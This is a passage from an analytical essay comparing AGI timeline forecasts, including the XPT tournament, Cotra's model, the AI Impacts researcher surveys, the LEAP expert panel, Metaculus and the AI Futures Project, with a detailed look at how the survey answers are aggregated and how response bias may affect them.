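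As the forecasters discussed the AGI question during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 42%, while the spread of the AI experts' answers tripled. With only five experts, one person changing their mind could have caused that increase, but it is hardly a sign of an emerging consensus.

A survey after the tournament suggests that many of the forecasts were unsettled. The superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, although they had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The survey's definition was stricter, requiring cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. But a different definition can't explain why the superforecasters put the chance of the world economy growing more than 15% in a single year at 3.8% by 2070 and only 3% by 2100. The chance by 2100 cannot be lower, because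 it includes every year up to 2070.

The tournament also doesn't show whose forecasts for 2050 to trust. Superforecasters' skill at predicting events a few years away may not carry over to technology decades away, and both groups underestimated AI progress on several of the tournament's short-range questions.

### Whether the forecasts are independent evidence

By 2022, several methods seemed to agree. The 2016 survey had given 2061 for machines doing every task, Cotra had calculated 2052 for transformative AI, and forecasters on the website Metaculus had also reached 2052. Most of Cotra's anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. Alexander wrote that an optimist would take the agreement as a sign that the different methods were finding the truth, but that it made him nervous.

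Agreement among forecasts is strong evidence only if the forecasters could easily have made different mistakes. Suppose three forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, where 1 means they always err together. Averaging them gives as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15, independent forecasts, so the second and third add very little. Nobody has measured the correlation for the 2050 forecasts, but there are several reasons to think it was high.

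The forecasters could see much of one another's work. The 2016 survey came before Cotra's report, so her result could not have influenced it, but she discussed the survey. The Metaculus forecasters could have read her report. XPT teams cited Metaculus and argued about Kurzweil's record, and some of the tournament's questions covered inputs to Cotra's model. Reciprocal scoring may have increased this influence, because a well-known date is a sensible guess at what other people will say.

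Cotra's model is the best candidate for separate evidence, because its inputs were figures for brains, prices and algorithms rather than opinions about when AI would arrive. But she had to choose many of those inputs herself. In the Astral Codex Ten comments in 2026, one reader suggested that social pressure might have determined the date in advance, without any intent to deceive. If the algorithmic input had been right, the reader argued, something else would have changed to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to adjust that input, because the study she used was the only one of its kind at the time. The reader answered that she had room to adjust elsewhere, since her 2022 revision had shortened the forecast through about five other changes.

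This dispute is hard to settle, but the XPT provides a partial test of how much the inputs matter. Its organisers put some of the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and kept her estimates of the computation needed for training. The chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the median moved to around 2080. Davidson's version, with Epoch AI's growth figures, gives 2030. Any match with the surveys' date of about 2050 therefore depends on the inputs rather than on the method alone.

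Quoting only Cotra and the surveys would also greatly overstate the agreement among forecasts, because other models gave different dates. A comparison by Epoch AI includes one based on general assumptions about how long difficult technologies take to develop, with little information about AI itself. It gave an 11% chance by 2050 and a median after 2100. Another, which extrapolated from the rate of important discoveries in AI, gave 8% by 2050 and a median after the year 3000. A model of when people could copy a brain in software gave 2064.

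Cotra's calculation therefore did more than repeat expert opinion, but it added little support for 2050. It reached that date by assuming a rate of algorithmic progress that proved far too low, so its agreement with the surveys was at least partly a coincidence.

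## How the survey date moved from 2060 to 2042

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers in 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions. In 2022 the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the strong sense, which covers every task, by 2060, only a year earlier than in the 2016 survey. The date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation, also moved earlier but remained more than 50 years later than the HLMI date.

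| | 2022 round | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| When researchers answered | June to August 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Where they had published | NeurIPS and ICML | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR | The same six venues |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 analysed, out of 2,052 |
| Even-chance year for HLMI | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 2047 | 2042 |
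| Even-chance year for FAOL | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The date from the 2022 survey appears in print as both 2059 and 2060. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave a wait of 37 years, which means 2059. When Grace and colleagues reprocessed the same answers to compare them with the 2023 answers, small changes to their code and better data cleaning moved the date to 2060.

AI Impacts published the results of the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and removed those from people they had invited by mistake. The 2023 round had more respondents, although AI Impacts calls the latest one the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time. The 2042 date reflects what respondents thought at the end of 2024, before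 they had seen any later AI systems.

The expected wait for HLMI, counted from the year of each survey, fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38, then 24, then 18. Under Platt's law it would have stayed near 30. The last two waits fall in the 15-to-25-year range that predictors have long favoured, a habit that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes as "moving horizon" bias. That habit can't explain the whole series, because the first two waits were longer.

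The 2022 respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, and the 2023 respondents gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. Both dates are still in the future, and no machine can yet do every task.

### One date from thousands of answers

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. For HLMI, some people gave the number of years until it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, with medians of 5, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, with medians of 10%, 30% and 50%. To combine the two kinds of answer, the analysts fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves, as in 2016.

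Averaging respondents' probability curves can give a different date from taking the median or mean of their answers. The simplest gamma curve, with a shape parameter of 1, is the exponential, which assumes the same chance of success in every year until the event happens. If someone gives a 50% chance of the event within *m* years, the probability within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−t/m). Suppose three respondents give a 50% chance within 10, 30 and 100 years. At 28 years, their probabilities are 86%, 48% and 18%, which average about 50%. The averaged curve therefore reaches 50% at about 28 years, while the median of the three answers is 30 years and their mean is about 47.

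If the third respondent says 1,000 years instead of 100, the mean jumps to 347 years, the median stays at 30, and the averaged curve reaches 50% after about 36 years. If the third respondent says "never", the curve reaches 50% after about 37 years. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years and found that the exact figure made no difference to their results. But it would have distorted a plain mean of the years. Among respondents who named a year for FAOL, the mean time to a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, and eight "never" answers in every thousand are enough to produce that.

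Averaging also widens the forecast in both directions. In the first version of the example, the averaged curve reaches 10% after 3.3 years, mostly because of the respondent who expects the event soon, and 90% after about 181 years, because of the one who expects a long wait. The middle respondent's curve reaches those levels after 4.6 and 100 years.

### What other ways of combining the answers give

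Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts in 2024 to see how far the dates depended on such choices. He first checked the fitted curves against the answers. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. One respondent thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%.

Part of the trouble was that the analysts fitted the curves by minimising the squared error in probability, which gives a miss of five percentage points the same weight near 50% as near 99%. But moving from 94% to 99% raises the odds from about 16 to 1 to 99 to 1, a much bigger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 55%. Adamczewski found that this method produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. He then tried a measure that penalises errors near certainty more heavily, and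 more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither made much difference to the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The averaging method mattered more. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. For every milestone he plotted, the median curve started lower than the mean curve and later rose above it, as in the example above. He preferred the median mainly for convenience, because it gives the same answer whether one combines probabilities or years, and he had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

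Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme forecasts more influence. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, making the event ten times less likely in their view, the ordinary average only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. He couldn't use this method for the headline result because so many individual curves were at practically 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such value can determine the result. He could still compare the two methods by capping the extreme values. The survey's ordinary average roughly matched the geometric mean of odds when every probability below 10% was treated as 10% and every probability above 90% as 90%.

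His largest change was to pool the answers about tasks and occupations. The wording of those two questions, and the questions that came before them, probably account for much of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, so he treated them as two versions of one question and gave them equal weight. The table compares his result with the original method. (His rerun of the original method put FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

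| Event and method | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling therefore moves the headline date from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski's reason for pooling was that readers remember only one number and had been choosing the earlier one. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. A reader commenting on *survey of 2 778 ai authors six parts in pictures*, a forum post about the survey, had the same worry, that the gap would let people pick whichever date suited their argument.

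One objection to pooling is that averaging two answers that differ by 69 years for unclear reasons produces a date that neither group gave. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on the question undefined. He replies that anyone who rejects pooling for this reason would also have to report the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers separately, which the original analysis did not do. His point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't make the pooled date of 2073 a better prediction. That date mainly shows that the researchers' support for a date before 2050 depends on asking them about tasks. The same problem remains in the 2024 round, where the date for tasks was 2042 and the date for occupations was 2098, well after 2050.

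### The disagreement behind the average

Individual answers varied widely around the combined dates. Of the people who gave a probability for HLMI within 20 years, 15% said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more. Of those who named a year by which HLMI had an even chance of arriving, 15% put it seven years away or less and another 15% put it at least 50 years away.

Opinion on FAOL was more polarised. In the fitted curves, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who thought it almost impossible by 2080 and 2100, and another who thought it almost certain. The average of such answers can be near 50% even if hardly anyone thinks the chance is 50%.

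Casual readers may have missed how much the individual forecasts differed, because the published charts showed a narrow band around the average, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. That band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, so it shrinks as more people answer. Grace and colleagues warned that it was thinner in 2023 because the sample was larger, not because opinions had converged. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the entire chart. Adamczewski's own chart shades only the middle half of the curves, which in the pooled forecast runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

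Some of this spread comes from how the questions were worded. Half of the people who gave probabilities put the chance that a shop worker's job would be automated by 2043 at 50% or more. Among those who instead named the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or sooner. If the same people had answered both versions, some would presumably have contradicted themselves. But people who saw identical questions also differed widely, so wording can't explain all of the disagreement.

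### Why the date fell by 13 years

The drop between 2022 and 2023 was probably not due to chance. Grace and colleagues found it statistically significant among respondents who named years, for both HLMI (p = 0.0001) and FAOL (p = 0.0052), using a test that limits the influence of extreme answers. The mix of question types does not explain the drop either. Respondents who give probabilities tend to expect later dates, but in 2023 even they put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample.

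The organisers added four venues in 2023, some of which cover a wider range of AI than NeurIPS and ICML. But 58% of the 2023 sample had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions were much like those of the other respondents. The two groups' FAOL dates were about six years apart, while the overall date moved 48 years earlier between the surveys.

A different mix of people within those venues could also have moved the date. Region is the clearest candidate, because in 2023 respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. They made up about 39% of those whose region was known. Even if the 2022 sample had included nobody who had studied in Asia, this would explain only about four years of the change (0.39 × 11), and the sample certainly included some. Respondents were also more likely to finish the questionnaire in 2023 (95%, against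 73% in 2022), but this probably matters less for HLMI than for questions near the end.

The forecast probably moved because of what researchers had seen between the two surveys. ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude all appeared in those fourteen months, and the forecast moved much further than it had in the previous six years. But the same period also brought two well-publicised open letters about the dangers of AI and the first serious attempts at regulation, so the surveys can't separate the effect of better systems from the effect of public discussion of them.

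The dates for individual tasks moved much less than the date for HLMI. If researchers had concluded that AI was improving faster than they had thought, the task dates should have moved as well. On average, the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier, and 11 of them moved later. Part of the difference is that the task dates had less room to move, since respondents expected most of these tasks within about ten years. Still, the wait for HLMI shrank by more than a third, and few of the waits for tasks can have shrunk by that proportion. Compared with 2016, the dates for most tasks had moved later, even though the date for HLMI had moved earlier.

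As in the 2019 survey, researchers do not seem to have worked out the distant date from the nearer ones. In 2023, the wait for HLMI also shrank by about 37%, from 38 years, and the wait for FAOL by about 35%, from 142 years. Such similar proportions seem to reflect a general sense that distant milestones had come closer, more than a new estimate of the remaining work.

Answers to one other question in the survey support the shorter wait for HLMI. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Someone who had worked in an area for five years and thought it had covered 20% of the distance would have 20 years to go at the same speed. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The calculation assumes steady progress, but 60% of respondents said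 their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half. If that acceleration continued, the wait would be shorter than projected. But respondents had to guess where "human level" lay, so the projection is partly another opinion about when AI will reach it.

The shift in 2023 was therefore probably a real change of opinion and a reasonable response to surprising systems. But a year of news was enough to shorten the forecast by 13 years, so 2060 was never a firm estimate, and 2042 may not be one either.

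### Who answers the survey

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023, and about 90% in 2024, did not reply. If people who expect advanced AI soon are more likely to take part, the dates will be too early. Public criticism has focused instead on the respondents' estimates of the risk of human extinction, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed. But the same kind of bias could affect the dates.

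Low response rates are normal for a survey of this size. A review of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but Grace and colleagues used it to estimate a rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers, with over 4,000 respondents, had a response rate of 4%. The ESPAI's rate was no worse than those of comparable surveys, but the people who replied may still think differently from those who did not.

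The organisers tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied. Their 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", although it linked to earlier surveys and carried some of the organisers' names. They also offered $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another random 5%. The group offered money replied substantially more often, so they offered everyone $50. In an article for AI Impacts, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says that she varied the affiliations and logos on the 2022 invitations, from Oxford University to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its concern about AI risk. She saw no systematic effect on who replied, but she describes this as an attempt to raise the response rate, not a careful experiment.

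About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey answered nothing, but nearly everyone who answered one question finished it. The sample did not consist mainly of enthusiasts, since only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Grace also reports that people who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of extinction as the whole sample. This is good evidence against one form of bias in the risk figures, though it doesn't directly test the dates.

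To check more directly whether the people who replied differed from those who had not, the organisers looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as the average, and women were also under-represented. Neither imbalance probably changed the date much, because citations had no significant effect on forecasts for HLMI and women made up only about a tenth of the researchers.

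People who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person surveyed. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents did, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey date earlier. The date would move by less than a year, because their share of the sample would rise only from about 39% to 46%.

Such comparisons cover only traits that the organisers could look up, and a researcher's opinion of AI forecasting is not one of them. In 2024 the organisers gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 did so, and two of them gave as one reason that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research. Grace concedes that bias from non-response is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. The 2023 payments came to about $139,000 at $50 each.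 For the same money, the organisers could have invited 4,000 researchers at random and paid $100 to each of the first 1,390 or so who replied. If $100 had persuaded that many, the response rate would have been about 35%, and the smaller sample might have represented the field better.

A participation bias that stayed the same from round to round would shift every date by a similar amount without creating a trend. Response rates were similar in the rounds that gave 2060 and 2047, so participation bias is less likely to explain the fall between those dates than errors in the dates themselves. The five-year change in 2024 is less certain, because the response rate had dropped by a third and the organisers had removed nearly a quarter of the replies.

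The most obvious gap in the sample is researchers at the leading AI companies. In 2023, people in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't. Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 round also thought researchers at frontier companies were probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. Researchers who no longer publish there aren't invited, so a higher response rate would not add them to the sample. They may have better information because they can see systems before release, but they also have a professional stake in fast progress.

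As a rough estimate of how much their absence could matter, suppose they deserved a tenth of the weight in the 2023 forecast and were all certain that HLMI would arrive by 2040. The combined forecast would then reach 50% when everyone else's was at about 44%, perhaps three or four years before 2047. Even this extreme assumption moves the date less than asking about occupations instead of tasks, which added 69 years.

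## Why one expert panel says 2050 while other forecasters say much sooner

At the end of 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2042. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered in spring 2026, after more than a year of further progress, but their median date for AGI was later, at 2050. Most other forecasts from 2026 fall between 2027 and the early 2030s. Some of the difference comes from LEAP's question, which is unusually demanding.

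### What LEAP asked

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey its panel every month until 2028. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. More than half of the experts are economists or policy specialists, whereas AI Impacts surveys people who publish AI research. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

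Panelists answered the AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and must beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

The word "every" makes this bar very high. An AI that outdid nine in ten accountants, lawyers and programmers would not qualify if it fell short in one other desk job, such as air traffic control. The cost limit is looser: an AI doing the work of a lawyer who costs $100 an hour could cost up to $500. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives a different definition, beating "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. That version compares AI with better human workers but is vaguer about the range of jobs.

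Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The experts' median probability was 80%, and their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

### The overall chance by 2050

The experts' 2050 forecast assumes that the panel will agree on AGI this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never does. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% accounts for that chance.

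| By the end of | Chance, assuming it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so if the probability rises evenly between those years, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. LEAP's experts therefore thought AGI by 2050 was slightly less likely than not, at about 40%, and a headline that they expect it by then would be misleading. The superforecasters' 2047 also corresponds to an overall chance of about 40%.

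These figures are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and multiplying medians does not necessarily give the median of the combined answers. Suppose three experts give AGI a 60%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50%, 90% and 20% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The two medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 30%.

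The error disappears if the experts who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, because the same expert then gives the median answer to both questions. The experts' answers probably follow roughly that pattern, so 40% should be close.

### Asking forecasters to predict a vote

LEAP asked when the panel would agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from asking when AGI will exist. An earlier LEAP question of this type led to a dispute. In 2025 the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

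Yarrow Bouchard noticed the mistake, and titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if rapid progress happened and 20% if it did not. The expert would then give the panel a 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, chance of choosing "rapid", well above the 23% chance the expert gives rapid progress itself.

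When experts predict a share of votes, their best answer depends on how error is measured. To adapt the example, suppose 90% of panelists would vote "rapid" if rapid progress happened and 20% if it did not. To minimise squared error, an expert should answer with the probability-weighted average, again about 36%. To minimise absolute error, the expert should answer 20%, the more likely result. LEAP used squared error, but few people would work out the best answer in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

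The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended this type of question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, whereas anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a stubborn panelist can still usefully predict what their peers will say. titotal accepted that questions must be scorable, but replied that one number cannot separate doubts about AI from doubts about the panel. Asking about both would solve this problem.

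Only part of this objection applies to the AGI question. Experts give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so they don't have to predict a share of votes. But the probability of agreement can differ from the probability of AGI. An expert who is 90% sure of AGI this century, and thinks the panel would recognise it about 89% of the time, should answer about 80%. If the panel took three years to agree, a forecast of agreement in 2050 would mean AGI in 2047.

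Panelists probably did not make such fine adjustments. LEAP's surveys are due to end in 2028, so there may be no panel to vote in 2050. Most panelists presumably just estimated when AGI would exist. The form of the question could move the date by a few years, but it cannot explain a twenty-year gap.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center had also asked whether there was likely to be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. In its canvassing, 45% of respondents thought this likely and 49% thought it unlikely. The 45% is a share of respondents, so it does not conflict with the 20% probability by 2039 that LEAP's figures imply.

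### Metaculus, company leaders and the Cybernews poll

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from volunteers. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that the site's nearly 2,000 contributors gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In late July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed a median of October 2032. Its main AGI question requires one system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car, answer questions in many fields and solve interview-level programming problems. Unlike LEAP's AGI, this system needs some physical skill, but it doesn't have to be cheap or outperform professionals at their jobs.

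Leaders of AI companies have given even earlier dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. OpenAI's Sam Altman said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's current term, which ends in January 2029. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI said in February 2026 that AI would reach human level on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, which is a less demanding standard than LEAP's. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%.

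AI company leaders, like their researchers, see new systems early but have a stake in fast progress. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, then moved the date to 2026. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about progress over the previous 18 months, while LEAP's experts had underestimated it.

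Some forecasts that AGI will arrive soon are hard to compare because they do not define AGI. The last prediction in investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* of October 2026 was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that nobody will know how to grade this prediction in a year's time without a definition.

In the same month, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% said it was impossible.

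Of the 103 respondents, 46.6% said AGI already exists or will arrive within two years, and 66% said it exists or will arrive within five. The middle answer is therefore three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031. It stays in that range without the 23 people who said AGI already exists, since 25 of the other 80 chose the next two years and 20 chose three to five years. But the sample is small. Even if Cybernews had picked it at random, the 22.3% figure for people who said AGI already exists could be off by about eight percentage points either way.

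### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, models how quickly AI could take over its own development. Its forecasts have shifted a lot, both earlier and later. The group's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, had AI fully automating coding in 2027, which Kokotajlo's team called the most likely year. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reports that the model the group released that December predicted an automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034.

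An automated coder is an AI that codes so well that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. This bar is far lower than LEAP's for AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies to estimate when an automated coder will arrive.

Kokotajlo guessed in August 2026 that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, a gain of 1 if their normal speed is 1. He expected this gain to double every five months, and the automated coder to arrive when programmers work 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

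As in Cotra's model, the result depends more on the growth rate than on the starting point. If AI had made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the gain would have to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the date would be only a year later. If the gain doubled every ten months instead of five, the date would move to early 2030.

In November the group moved its dates forward again because of a study by METR, an evaluation organisation that had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

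Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of so large a speedup by November had been less than 4%. Extrapolating from the speedup in several ways, they got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They all now expect this in 2027, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030.

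They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In both forecasts, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development.

METR's evidence is weaker than the size of this revision might suggest. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. It also reports that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace plausible. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

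The conclusion also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real but concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. Yet in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50% and worries that some people expect superintelligence that year.

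| Forecaster | When | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | About 40% by 2050, 50% by 2057 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system passes four tests, including assembling a model car | 50% by October 2032 |
| Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Middle answer 2029 to 2031 |
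| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work, with no deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

### Doubts about current methods

Several prominent researchers think today's systems are much further from human intelligence. Mint's *Future of AI* lists Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng among those who argue that AI still has a long way to go. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, maintained in September 2026 that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction.

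The best-known survey result on this side comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)'s 2025 panel on the future of AI research. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a judgement about methods rather than dates, so a researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI in 2035 if they thought somebody would find a better method by then.

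Some Cybernews respondents must have thought something like this. In that poll, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said AGI already exists or will within five years. If all 103 people answered both questions, at least 19 gave both answers. Some of them may have thought the breakthrough had already happened.

Doubts about current methods are therefore a weaker guide to dates than they seem. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who argues that current AI agents are nowhere near general ability, still expects AGI in about a decade. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that many sceptics now concede AGI could arrive within 20 years. By comparison, LEAP's median expert gives only about a 40% chance that the panel will recognise AGI within 24 years.

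### How much each disagreement explains

Differing definitions explain part of the gap between LEAP and Metaculus, whose unconditional forecasts reach a 50% chance about 24 years apart. The 2022 tournament, the XPT, suggests how many years a broader definition might add, because the same groups forecast both a checklist of four abilities and AGI. The superforecasters' dates for the two were about 17 years apart, and the experts' dates were about ten years apart. If the difference is similar today, the definition accounts for 10 to 17 of the 24 years.

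But the dates in the XPT were also further away, and the broader definition lengthened the expected wait by 40% to 45%. The same proportion would turn Metaculus's wait of roughly seven years into ten, so the definition would explain only about three years of the gap. Narrowing the estimate much further would require a survey that asks the same people about both definitions now.

Differences in definition explain almost none of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues describe their AI for white-collar work as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as LEAP's standard of beating the 90th-percentile professional. LEAP also limits the system's cost and requires it to be commercially available, but these conditions would hardly take decades to meet. Yet the AI Futures Project gives its event at least a 35% chance before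 2028, while LEAP's figures imply about 20% by 2039.

The mix of professions on the panel seems to matter little. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave median dates only three years apart. In the panel's first three waves, the institute compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists to the questions about AI progress. It found a statistically significant difference in 7.8% of the comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. However, most of those questions concerned nearer events than AGI.

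Self-selection, already a concern with the polls at AGI conferences, probably matters more. LEAP invited people from several professions, many of whom are less committed to the subject than people who start AI companies, join the AI Futures Project or forecast on Metaculus. This could explain much of the gap, but it doesn't show which group is right.

The disagreement over whether AI will speed up AI research could explain nearly all of the gap with the AI Futures Project. Suppose AGI is 24 years away at the pace of recent years. If progress doubles in speed and stays there, AGI arrives in 12 years, in 2038. If the speed instead doubles every year, the first three years bring 14 years' worth of progress (2 + 4 + 8). In the fourth year, at 16 times the old pace, the remaining ten years' worth takes less than eight months, so AGI arrives in mid-2030.

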